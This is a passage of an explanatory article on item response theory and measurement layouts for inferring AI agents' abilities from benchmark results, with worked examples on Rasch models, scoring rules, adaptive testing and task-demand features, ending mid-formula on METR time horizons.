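# Item response theory and measurement layouts for inferring the abilities of AI agents

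## Why is an average score not a measure of ability?

Item response theory and measurement layouts are statistical models that estimate what a person, animal or machine can do from the tasks it passed and failed. Item response theory comes from educational testing and is decades old. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced measurement layouts for artificial agents, borrowing a style of inference from research on animal cognition. Both use the same kind of data. According to *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), every evaluation of an AI system produces a table with a row for each system, a column for each task and a score in each cell. Most evaluators then average each row and publish the result. The average discards the differences between tasks, which both kinds of model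 need to estimate ability.

Burden and colleagues open with the example of an agent in a three-dimensional arena that has to fetch a reward from behind one of three walls. The task requires object permanence (understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight), memory of which wall to go to, and the ability to navigate over ramps to get there. If the agent fails, it could lack any one of these abilities, and the result does not show which. Success is also ambiguous, because an agent without object permanence might reach the reward if its training had rewarded walking forward some number of steps and then turning left.

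Other tasks help identify which ability the agent lacks. If the same agent can handle ramps when the reward is in plain view, and can handle tasks that strain its memory, then it probably lacks object permanence. Burden and colleagues call this reasoning "triangulation".

### The same average from different failures

In an invented example, agent A cannot handle ramps and agent B has no object permanence, but both are otherwise perfect. The original test has ten items of four kinds, and the revised test has ten items of the same kinds in different proportions.

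| Kind of item | Original test: items | A passes | B passes | Revised test: items | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in view, flat ground | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward in view, ramp | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Reward out of sight, flat ground | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward out of sight, ramp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** | **6** | **10** | **3** | **7** |

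The agents tie at 60% on the original test. On the revised test, B beats A by 70% to 30%, though neither agent has changed. A test with many out-of-sight rewards on flat ground would put A ahead. The averages in the bottom row of the table depend on both the agents and the tasks the test's author chose.

Burden and colleagues specified the behaviour of 30 simulated agents, two of which closely resembled this pair. One passed 95% of tasks without a ramp but only 10% of tasks with one. The other was biased to the left: it passed 95% of tasks when the reward was on the left, 60% when it was straight ahead and 30% when it was on the right. Both had an average score of 0.61, so a developer who saw only that score would not know which fault to fix.

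Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put the dependence on the mix into a formula. Let *s*(*z*) be a model's success rate on questions of difficulty *z*. Its score on a benchmark of *n* questions is then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i),$$

an average over whatever difficulties the benchmark happens to contain. The gap between two models is an average of the same sort. So if one model is better on easy questions and the other on hard ones, the mix can decide which of them leads. Of 25 popular benchmarks, 10 had a spread of difficulties that departed from an even one by at least a tenth of the whole range, on average. That is not a count of bad benchmarks, because an even spread is only a default for evaluators who have no view about which difficulties matter. Sun and colleagues also prove a reassuring result: two models keep their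 order whenever the gap between them is large enough relative to the mismatch in difficulties.

An average score may be nearly all one needs on a fixed test of one fairly uniform skill. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, estimated abilities for more than 3,000 language models and could closely reconstruct the models' raw accuracies from the estimates. Models with identical accuracy received different ability estimates, and between 23% and 31% of models moved by more than ten places in the ranking, but ten places is a small change among 3,000 models. The case against averages is much stronger where tasks combine several requirements, as they do for agents, or where the next test will differ from the last.

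### Ability, difficulty and demand

The *subject* is the system under evaluation. It may be a model alone or a model with its scaffold, the software that supplies tools and lets it retry after errors. Truong and Koyejo point out that the scaffold contributes to the score, so an ability estimated from agent tasks belongs partly to the scaffold. An *item* is one task instance that a subject attempts and is scored on.

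The models estimate *ability* (many authors write "capability"), which is how high a demand the subject can meet. Ability is a latent trait, meaning that it cannot be observed directly and has to be inferred from its effects on scores. The word can suggest more than the statistics support. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines ability as a latent measure of performance within a specified benchmark domain and evaluation protocol, and warns against treating it as general intelligence.

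An item's *demand* is easy to confuse with its *difficulty*. Demand is how much of a particular ability the item requires, regardless of how anyone performs on it. A reward 20 metres away, for example, places a demand of 20 metres on navigation for every agent. Difficulty is a single number for how hard the item is, which analysts estimate from subjects' performance, so the estimate may change with a different set of agents. The underlying problem, which *BRIDGE* (2026) describes, is that estimated abilities and difficulties have no fixed zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty, for instance, leaves all the predictions unchanged. *BRIDGE* addresses this by tying the difficulty scale to the time that people need for the tasks.

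A *demand tag* is a recorded value of a demand, such as "distance: 20 metres". The term also covers features that aren't demands but may affect the result, such as whether the reward is on the left or the right, which matters a lot for an agent biased towards one side. Someone has to choose the tags and fill them in, and can make mistakes in doing so.

### From an ability to a probability of success

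Subtracting the demand (or the difficulty) from the ability gives the *margin*. A positive margin makes success likely and a negative one makes it unlikely, but a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, and a margin can be any number. The usual bridge between them is the logistic function,

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

| Margin *x* | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
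| Probability σ(*x*) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards both ends. In the simplest item response model, the probability of success is σ(ability − difficulty). Layouts often use σ(ability − demand) as a building block, which gives ability the same unit as demand. Burden and colleagues imagine an agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres. If one metre counts as one unit of margin, the agent would reach a reward at 18 metres 88% of the time, at 20 metres half of the time and at 23 metres 5% of the time. Its ability is therefore the distance at which it is equally likely to succeed or fail, not a distance at which success is guaranteed.

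An ability defined in this way need not change when the mix of items does. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and questions graded from 0 to 5 by how much knowledge of natural science they demand. The model answered 62% of the questions correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40%, but the success rate at each level, the curve through those rates and the ability estimate would stay the same. This assumes that the repeated questions are typical of their level. Questions tagged "5" that are harder in some way the tags leave out would change the curve.

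The logistic function runs from ability to results, whereas an evaluator has the results and wants the ability. Bayes' rule turns the inference round:

$$p(\theta \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)}.$$

Here θ is the unknown, such as an ability, and *x* is the observed results. The *prior* p(θ) is how probable each value of θ was before the results came in. The *likelihood* p(*x* | θ) is how probable these results would be if θ had that value. The *posterior* p(θ | *x*) is how probable each value is given the results. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by p(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

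Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent that failed to fetch its reward lacks exactly one of object permanence, memory and navigation, each with a prior probability of one third. It passes 10% of the tasks that need the missing ability and 90% of all others. The failure behind the wall has a likelihood of 0.9 whichever ability is missing, so the three probabilities stay at one third and the evaluator has learned nothing about the cause. The agent then passes a ramp task with the reward in view, a result with a likelihood of 0.1 if navigation is missing and 0.9 otherwise. It also passes a task that tests memory alone, a result with a likelihood of 0.1 if memory is missing and 0.9 otherwise. The posterior probability that object permanence is missing is now 82%, with 9% for each of the others.

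The posterior for an ability on a continuous scale is a curve instead of three numbers. A wide curve means many values remain plausible, and further informative results narrow it. But the calculation only divides belief among the possibilities the analyst included. If the agent had failed because of the wall's colour, the calculation would still have given 82% for object permanence.

### How to score a prediction

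An estimated ability gives a probability of success on any item whose demands are known, and evaluators can check these predictions against actual results. The check is fair only on *held-out* data, meaning items not used in the estimation, because a flexible enough model can reproduce the results it was fitted to. Burden and colleagues set aside a fifth of their items for this check.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If the prediction is 0.8, the squared difference is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when the agent succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when it fails. On the original invented test, a forecaster who predicts Agent A's average, 0.6, for every item has a squared difference of 0.16 on the six items the agent passes and 0.36 on the four it fails, for a Brier score of 0.24.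 A forecaster who knows that the agent has trouble with ramps, and predicts 0.9 for flat ground and 0.1 for ramps, scores 0.01.

*R-squared* is 1 minus the ratio of a predictor's squared error to that of always predicting the mean. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the mean, and a negative value is worse. For the forecaster aware of the ramps, it is 1 − 0.01/0.24, or about 0.96. R-squared is mostly useful for graded scores, such as the share of points an agent collects.

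*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Predicting the average for every item makes every pair a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. As Zhou and colleagues note, average accuracy cannot separate the items a system will pass from those it will fail.

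*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If predictions are well calibrated, about 70% of the items given a 70% chance of success are successes. Zhou and colleagues measure calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between prediction and success rate across them. Halving all of a predictor's probabilities leaves its ranking of items unchanged, so a predictor can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Using Agent A's average score as the predicted chance of success on every item is perfectly calibrated on the original test, where A succeeds on six items in ten, but it is useless for ranking because every item gets the same probability. On the revised test, where A succeeds on three in ten, the same prediction is also badly calibrated.

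Held-out results for the simulated agent that struggled with ramps show the same thing. Predicting its average for every item gave a Brier score of 0.240, with almost no calibration error. The measurement layout's predictions were slightly worse calibrated, but their Brier score was better, at 0.060, because they separated the items with ramps from the rest.

### Explaining and predicting

People want ability estimates so they can explain past results and predict new ones. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of those abilities. By comparing the two, we can predict that the system will fail the item and explain why, since the item demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2.

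A measurement layout can correctly identify an agent's fault and still predict its results little better than the average score does. The layout of Burden and colleagues correctly identified the fault in the agent with the pull to the left, but its predictions had a Brier score of 0.222, against 0.234 for the plain average. Part of the reason is chance that no model can remove. With the reward straight ahead, the agent passed six times in ten.

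A wrong explanation that predicts well is the more dangerous kind. Burden and colleagues also simulated an agent that had no object permanence and went to the place where it had last seen the reward, which works on nearly all of their tasks. The researchers who fitted the layout didn't know how their colleagues had built the agent, and they concluded that it had object permanence. The layout's predictions had a Brier score of 0.026, though the plain average did better still, at 0.007, because the agent passed almost every task. The agent fails certain tasks in which the lights go out before the reward rolls behind a screen, because going to where the reward was last visible takes it into lava. In a test made up mainly of those tasks, the same ability estimate would predict success on items that the agent fails every time.

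## How does item response theory estimate ability from successes and failures?

Item response theory needs only the table of scores. The model estimates an ability for every subject and a difficulty for every item from the same successes and failures, so nobody has to record what the items demand. This makes the method easy to apply to any benchmark with published item-by-item results. However, each estimate depends on the other subjects and items in the table, and most objections to the method stem from this dependence.

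### The one-, two- and three-parameter models

Let θ*ᵢ* be the ability of subject *i* and *bⱼ* the difficulty of item *j*. The one-parameter model, which has a single number for each item, is the simple one from the previous section:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j).$$

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published this model in 1960 in *Probabilistic Models for Some Intelligence and Attainment Tests*, and it is usually named after him. According to Truong and Koyejo, the formula had already appeared elsewhere. Rasch's own contribution was the requirement that a comparison between two people must not depend on which items they took.

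Allan Birnbaum added two further parameters in his part of Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968). The two-parameter model gives each item a *discrimination* *aⱼ*, which sets how steeply the probability of success rises with ability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big).$$

An item with high discrimination separates subjects whose ability is just below its difficulty from those whose ability is just above it. An agent task whose result depends partly on luck, such as whether a web page loads in time, would have low discrimination.

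The three-parameter model allows for guessing. A parameter *cⱼ* sets a floor under the probability of success, about 0.25 for a question with four options:

$$P(\text{success}) = c_j + (1 - c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big).$$

The table gives the probability of success on an item of difficulty 0 under each model.

| Ability | One-parameter | Two-parameter, *a* = 2 | Three-parameter, *a* = 2, *c* = 0.25 |
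|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With a guessing floor, a subject whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds more than half of the time. This matters for multiple-choice questions, but much less for tasks such as repairing a program, which an agent will hardly ever do by guessing.

### Estimating one ability

Suppose a test has three items with known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. A subject gets the two easier items right and the hardest one wrong. Under the Rasch model the probability of this result is the product of three probabilities:

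$$L(\theta) = \sigma(\theta+1)\;\sigma(\theta)\;\big[1-\sigma(\theta-1)\big].$$

| Ability θ | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of right, right, wrong | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the ability that makes the observed result most probable. Setting the slope of log *L* to zero shows that, at this ability, the expected number of successes equals the actual number.

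$$\sigma(\theta+1)+\sigma(\theta)+\sigma(\theta-1) = 2$$

The solution is θ ≈ 0.80, where the three probabilities are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45. The estimate must rise if the subject passed more items than a trial value of θ predicts, and fall if the subject passed fewer.

The equation uses only the total of 2, so a subject that failed the easiest item and passed the two harder ones would also get 0.80. Statisticians call the total score a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once the total is known, the pattern of answers adds nothing about ability. Truong and Koyejo point out that ranking models by accuracy assumes this. In the two-parameter model, the total is not sufficient. If the hardest item had a discrimination of 2 and the other two stayed at 1, the right-right-wrong subject would get about 0.52 and the wrong-right-right subject about 1.31, because success on an item with higher discrimination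 counts for more.

A subject that passes all three items has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, since a higher ability always makes three successes more probable. Adding a prior over abilities solves this. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on medical questions, estimates ability as the average of the posterior, which stays finite even for such extreme patterns. With only three items, however, the prior strongly affects the estimate. If abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable ability is about 0.93 after three successes, and 0.3 after two, compared with 0.80 without the prior.

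### Which items tell most about a subject

The standard error of the estimate comes from *Fisher information*, a measure of how much an item's result narrows down the ability. For a Rasch item it is

$$I_j(\theta) = P_j(1-P_j),$$

where *Pⱼ* is the subject's probability of success on that item. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the summed information.

| Item difficulty | Probability of success at θ = 0.80 | Information |
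|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | **0.58** |

So the standard error is 1/√0.58, or about 1.3. Two standard errors either way is roughly the range from −1.8 to 3.4. On an item of difficulty 0, those abilities correspond to success rates of about 14% and 97%, which means that three answers have told the evaluator very little. (The usual formula is itself only approximate with so few items.)

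Information peaks at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely, and falls towards zero as the result becomes predictable. A fourth item of difficulty 0.8 would reduce the standard error to 1.1, but one of difficulty 5 would leave it at 1.3, because the subject would almost certainly fail it. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take at least 45 items, even if their difficulty exactly matched the subject's ability. A two-parameter item has information *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), so when ability equals difficulty, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1. Its information also falls faster as ability moves away from that difficulty.

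Ordinary benchmark results show this effect. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares three language models on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems that has become easy for them, and on one of the paper's own proof-writing tasks. Scores range from 87.6% to 91.5% on MATH 500 and from 35% to 94% on the proof task. The two tests may not require quite the same ability, but MATH 500 could not have separated the models widely in any case, because all three nearly always solve its problems.

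Adaptive testing uses this by choosing each item based on the answers so far. The evaluator starts from a rough ability estimate, runs the item with the most information at that value, re-estimates the ability and repeats until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, report that adaptive selection across 22 benchmarks and 172 language models came within 2% of the full accuracies using 1% to 18% of the items. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark of 4,985 items, about 31 items were enough for a reliability of 95%. The best items change as a model improves. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that the most informative questions late in a simulated training run were very different from those at the start. Adaptive selection needs difficulties from earlier runs, and, according to *Are We Testing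 Too Much?* (2026), it takes more wall-clock time and gives each model a different test, which makes results harder to reproduce. The plain pass rate on the chosen items also stops being useful. According to *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which follows one agent through successive versions, it need not approximate the rate on the whole benchmark. Under the Rasch model, the procedure selects items that the subject passes about half the time, so a strong agent and a weak one can both end up near 50%.

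### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

At first, nobody knows how difficult a new benchmark's items are. A subject is able if it passes difficult items, and an item is difficult if able subjects fail it, so the analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. A computer can start with every ability and difficulty at 0, so that every predicted probability is 0.5. It then raises the ability of each subject that passed more items than predicted, and the difficulty of each item that fewer subjects passed than predicted. It recalculates the predictions and repeats the adjustments until they no longer improve the likelihood of the whole table.

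This *joint* estimation gives biased difficulties on short tests, and adding more subjects does not remove the bias. Each new subject brings a new unknown ability, which is badly estimated from that subject's few answers, and errors in those abilities then distort the estimated difficulties. Truong and Koyejo consider the bias small for benchmarks with more than 100 items. For shorter tests, the analyst can use Rasch's sufficient statistic, comparing only subjects with the same total score so that the abilities drop out of the equations. Another option is to average over the possible abilities. This also works for the two- and three-parameter models, but it requires an assumption about how abilities are distributed in the population of subjects, usually that the distribution is normal.

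Scores determine only the differences between abilities and difficulties, as the example of adding 5 to every number showed, so the analyst has to choose a zero. The analyst can set the average ability to 0, fix the difficulty of one item, or, less strictly, use a prior centred on 0. The choice affects how the numbers should be interpreted. If eleven agents average 0 and a twelfth joins with an ability of 2.4, resetting the average to 0 lowers the estimate for each of the other eleven by 0.2, although none of them has become worse.

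All these methods multiply probabilities across items, which is valid only under *local independence*, meaning that once a subject's ability and the items' difficulties are known, the result on one item gives no further information about the result on another. Two questions about the same passage can violate this assumption, as can two tasks that depend on the same broken tool, or repeated attempts at the same item. Suppose an agent that always behaves identically takes the three-item test four times. The estimate stays at 0.80, but the calculated standard error falls from 1.3 to 0.65, even though the last nine of the twelve results add no information. A fitted model's error bars are therefore too narrow when items or attempts share causes of failure.

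### What follows if the Rasch model fits

Take two subjects with abilities 1 and 0. On an item of difficulty 0 they succeed 73% and 50% of the time, a gap of 23 points. On an item of difficulty 2 they succeed 27% and 12% of the time, a gap of 15. The gap in percentage points depends on the item, but the ratio of the odds (successes to failures) does not:

$$\frac{P_{1j}/(1-P_{1j})}{P_{2j}/(1-P_{2j})} = e^{\theta_1-\theta_2}.$$

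Here the ratio is *e*, or about 2.7, on every item, because the difficulty cancels. Rasch called this property *specific objectivity*. By the same algebra, the comparison between two items does not depend on who takes them. If the model fits, an evaluator can compare two agents that took different halves of a calibrated benchmark, and can calibrate a new item on whichever subjects are available. The estimates still vary by chance, and they are imprecise when the test is far too easy.

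In the two-parameter model the ratio becomes *e* to the power *aⱼ*(θ₁ − θ₂), which changes from item to item. The size of one subject's advantage over another therefore depends on the item, but which subject is better does not. Psychometricians disagree about what to do when items differ like this. Rasch's followers treat his model as a requirement and would discard items that don't fit it, because in their view the items do not all measure the same thing. Others reply that real data never fit exactly, and that discarding items to keep a simple model wastes information. Truong and Koyejo take neither side and recommend testing the fit first, which seems right for AI benchmarks, where a bad fit can have mundane causes.

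Misfit can also help find faulty questions. If all questions measure one ability, models with high total scores should do better on each of them, so a question that stronger models tend to fail is suspect. Truong and Koyejo describe using this principle to search nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where it worked best, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, with faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

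### Agents that repair code

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of eleven coding agents, each a model with a scaffold such as Claude Code or Codex. They built 250 tasks by inserting security vulnerabilities into real open-source repositories. The agent receives the code and a description of the threats to the system, but not the location or number of the vulnerabilities. A repair passes if it blocks the test exploits and leaves the software's normal functions working. Each agent attempted every task four times.

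The researchers modeled the number of passes out of four as a binomial count with success probability σ(θ − *b*) and set the average ability to 0. They refitted the model to 300 resamples of the data to get intervals. The agents fell into three tiers.

| Tier | Agents | Predicted success on the task of median difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra, Muse Wonder | 77% |
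| Middle | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 61% |
| Lower | GLM 5.3, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4, Qwen 3.8 Max | 42% |

Ranking the agents by ability gives the same order as ranking them by average pass rate, because every agent made the same number of attempts at every task. Item response theory also places agents and tasks on a common scale. Of the 250 tasks, 66 (interval 48 to 78) have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent should pass each of them less than half of the time. Agents still solved some of these 66 tasks, since only 20 of the 250 went unsolved by every agent on every attempt.

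The fit also predicts success rates on tasks other than the median one. Based on the table, the top tier's odds of success are about 4.6 times the lower tier's. If the Rasch model holds, this ratio is the same for every task, so on a task that a typical lower-tier agent repairs 10% of the time, a top-tier agent should succeed about 34% of the time.

Other results in the same study give some reason to doubt that one ability per agent is enough. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar average pass rates, 67.1% and 64.2%. If their abilities are nearly equal, they should have mixed results (some passes and some failures in four attempts) on about the same number of tasks. But Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on only 44. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The leader also changes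 with the type of weakness, and GPT-6 Astra, fourth overall, comes first in three of the ten classes. Chance will produce some of these differences among agents whose intervals overlap. But in all three models the abler subject has the better chance on every item, so if the differences are stable, changing the discrimination or guessing parameters can't explain them, and each agent needs several abilities.

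### Whole benchmarks as items

Agents rarely attempt all the same tasks, and most published results are averages for whole benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI applies a similar model to these averages in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, treats each benchmark as an item and uses a system's average score on it in place of a pass or a fail. The model estimates one capability for each AI system, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

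The model includes a slope because some benchmarks have a wider range of question difficulties than others. If half of a benchmark's questions had difficulty −2 and half had difficulty 2, raising a system's ability from 0 to 1 would raise its score from 50% to 61%. If all the questions had difficulty 0, the same improvement would raise it from 50% to 73%. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulties therefore behaves like a single item with low discrimination.

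The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and no system has to take them all. When some systems have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder and by how much. Chains of these overlaps make it possible to compare systems that never took the same benchmark. The index can therefore track progress for longer than any single benchmark, which stops being informative once most systems score near 100%. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rose linearly over time, although the model uses no information about dates or computing power.

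How much that straight line means depends on the scale. Epoch sets the index's zero and unit by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post that extends the model. Those choices don't affect whether the line is straight, but the choice of a logistic curve can, because it determines how large a gain in capability a given gain in score represents. A differently shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises this objection and compares the index to IQ, whose intervals also come from modelling assumptions. The order of the systems is better supported than the claim that two gains of ten points are equally large.

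### Dependence on the subjects and items in the table

The index and the CWE-bench fit both place a system relative to the others in the table. Truong and Koyejo call the "population" of AI models arbitrary, because it consists of whichever models researchers chose to evaluate. If the same items are hard in the same order for all subjects, Rasch's invariance can hold, and the choice of models should affect only where zero falls on the scale. That order clearly differs between people and machines, since some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, according to the post on the four-axis index. Difficulties fitted to AI systems would therefore be wrong for people, and could also be wrong for a future system built or trained very differently from those in the table.

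The choice of items also affects the ranking. The eleven agents rank similarly on CWE-bench's 100 public tasks and its 150 private ones, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but Gemini 4 Argon leads on the public tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tie for the lead on the private ones. Small reversals like this are compatible with a single underlying scale and some noise. Changing the kinds of weakness the tasks cover would matter more, because the leader varies between classes of weakness.

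Hernández-Orallo (2026) objects in *Artificiality's First Exam* that difficulty becomes circular when current AI systems define it, and that models relying on a population cannot anticipate the difficulty of an item nobody has solved. He proposes calculating difficulty from the way an item is built. The 20 unsolved tasks in CWE-bench illustrate the second problem. An item with no successes has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty, just as an agent with a perfect record has no finite maximum-likelihood ability. The scores show that these tasks are hard for the eleven agents, but not whether a slightly better agent would solve them or whether they are far beyond anything now available.

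Educational testing has a standard answer to part of the objection, which is to link tables through *anchor items* that appear in both. Suppose three anchor items had difficulties of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 in last year's fit and −1.3, −0.3 and 0.7 in this year's. All three have dropped by 0.8. If the items themselves have not changed, the drop comes from the new group's different zero point, and adding 0.8 to every ability and difficulty in the new fit puts both years on one scale. Shared subjects can also link tables, which is how Epoch joins its benchmarks. Two tables with no items or subjects in common cannot be linked from their scores alone.

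Anchors work only if they stay equally hard for a subject of given ability. AI benchmarks are especially vulnerable because anchor items may leak into training data. If the new systems have memorised the anchors, those items look easier relative to the new items than they really are, so the linking step adds too much and the new systems appear more able than they are. Shifts of 0.8, 0.8 and 2.5 across three anchors would suggest a problem, but three equally memorised anchors would show no such mismatch. Private items reduce the risk. Linking also cannot fix a benchmark that a single ability cannot describe, because it moves the whole scale without changing the order of the items.

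### Why an item is hard

A fitted difficulty reflects how often subjects failed an item and how able they were, but not why they failed. A CWE-bench task might come out at a difficulty of 2 because the repository is large, because the same flaw occurs in five places and agents tend to find four, or because the model provider's safety filter refused the request, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count as a failure. A better search tool might help an agent find the fifth place but would not prevent the refusal. Since the difficulty is the same in both cases, a developer cannot use it to decide what to fix or to predict which task the fix will make easier.

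Sometimes the reason is faulty marking. Truong and colleagues estimate that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics problems for schoolchildren, are faulty. In one case, the grader accepted an answer of 7 dollars but rejected 7.00 dollars. This makes the item look difficult for a model that writes out the cents, however well it does arithmetic.

Psychometricians have long tried to model what makes an item hard. Truong and colleagues trace the idea to Susan Embretson, who proposed in 1998 to identify features such as the number of reasoning steps or the level of abstraction, and to derive an item's difficulty from them. This approach requires more than the table of scores, because someone has to decide which features matter and record them for every item.

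## How can known task demands and several abilities enter the model?

The Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer used item features 25 years before Embretson's proposal. In *The linear logistic test model as an instrument in educational research* (1973), he kept the Rasch formula for the probability of success but calculated each item's difficulty from the operations needed to solve it, rather than estimating each difficulty separately. His items were differential calculus problems, which may require the product rule, the chain rule or both. Fischer's model still had only one ability per subject, but other psychometricians extended item response theory to include several. Measurement layouts draw on both Fischer's use of item features and these models with several abilities.

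### Difficulty as a sum of features

In Fischer's model, the difficulty of item *j* is

$$b_j = \sum_k q_{jk}\,\eta_k + c.$$

Here *qⱼₖ* is the amount of feature *k* in item *j*, which the analyst records before looking at any scores. The weight η*ₖ* is how much one unit of the feature adds to the difficulty, and the analyst estimates it from the scores. The constant *c* sets the zero of the scale.

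Suppose the constant is −2 for the agents in the arena, each metre of distance to the reward adds 0.1, and a ramp adds 1.5 (these numbers are invented). The last column is for an agent with an ability of 1.

| Item | Calculation | Difficulty | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres, flat | −2 + 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.92 |
| 20 metres, flat | −2 + 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 5 metres, ramp | −2 + 0.5 + 1.5 | 0 | 0.73 |
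| 20 metres, ramp | −2 + 2 + 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.38 |

A hundred such items need three numbers instead of a hundred difficulties. An evaluator who had run only the first three kinds of item could also predict the fourth, whereas the Rasch model cannot make predictions for an item that nobody has attempted.

The price is a strict assumption. Two items with the same features must have exactly the same difficulty, and on real tests they rarely do. One ramp may be slippery, or its colour may blend into the floor. In *Explanatory Item Response Models* (2004), Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson brought Fischer's model into a wider family of regression models, which includes versions with an error term for whatever the features miss:

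$$b_j = \sum_k q_{jk}\,\eta_k + c + \varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim N(0,\sigma_\varepsilon^2).$$

The standard deviation σ_ε measures the variation in difficulty that the features don't explain. If it is 1 in the arena example, the difficulty of a new 20-metre ramp item probably lies between −0.5 and 3.5, which puts the agent's chance of success between 8% and 82%. A forecast of 38% with no error term would hide that uncertainty. If the ramp items happen to be darker than the flat ones, the weight for ramps includes some of the effect of darkness, so it can't be read as the effect of ramps alone.

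De Boeck and Wilson's family also lets the analyst explain abilities by properties of the subjects. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) explain both task difficulty and agent ability for coding agents. They fit a Rasch model to published results, freeze the difficulties and predict them from features of the tasks with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. Some of the features are grades that a language model gives each task, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. Others are embeddings, lists of numbers by which a language model represents a text, here taken from material such as the problem statement, the reference solution and the tests. An agent's ability is the sum of one number for its language model and one for its scaffold, so the researchers can predict results for a pairing that nobody has run.

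They tested the task features on four coding benchmarks by hiding some tasks and predicting which agents would solve them. On all four, the features beat a baseline that predicted each agent's average success rate for every task. Such predictions are useful to benchmark designers because a single evaluation run on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software repair tasks, costs $350 to $500 on average. But the individual numbers in an embedding have no names, so they explain little about why a task is hard and don't show a designer what to change.

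### Human time as the only demand

The best-known model of this kind for AI agents uses a single feature. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tags each task with the time a skilled human needs for it. An agent's 50% *time horizon*, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined it, is the human time of the tasks that the agent completes half of the time. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve for each agent, and the curve runs over the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One can write it as

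$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta_i(\log_2 h_i - \log_2 t_j)\big),$$

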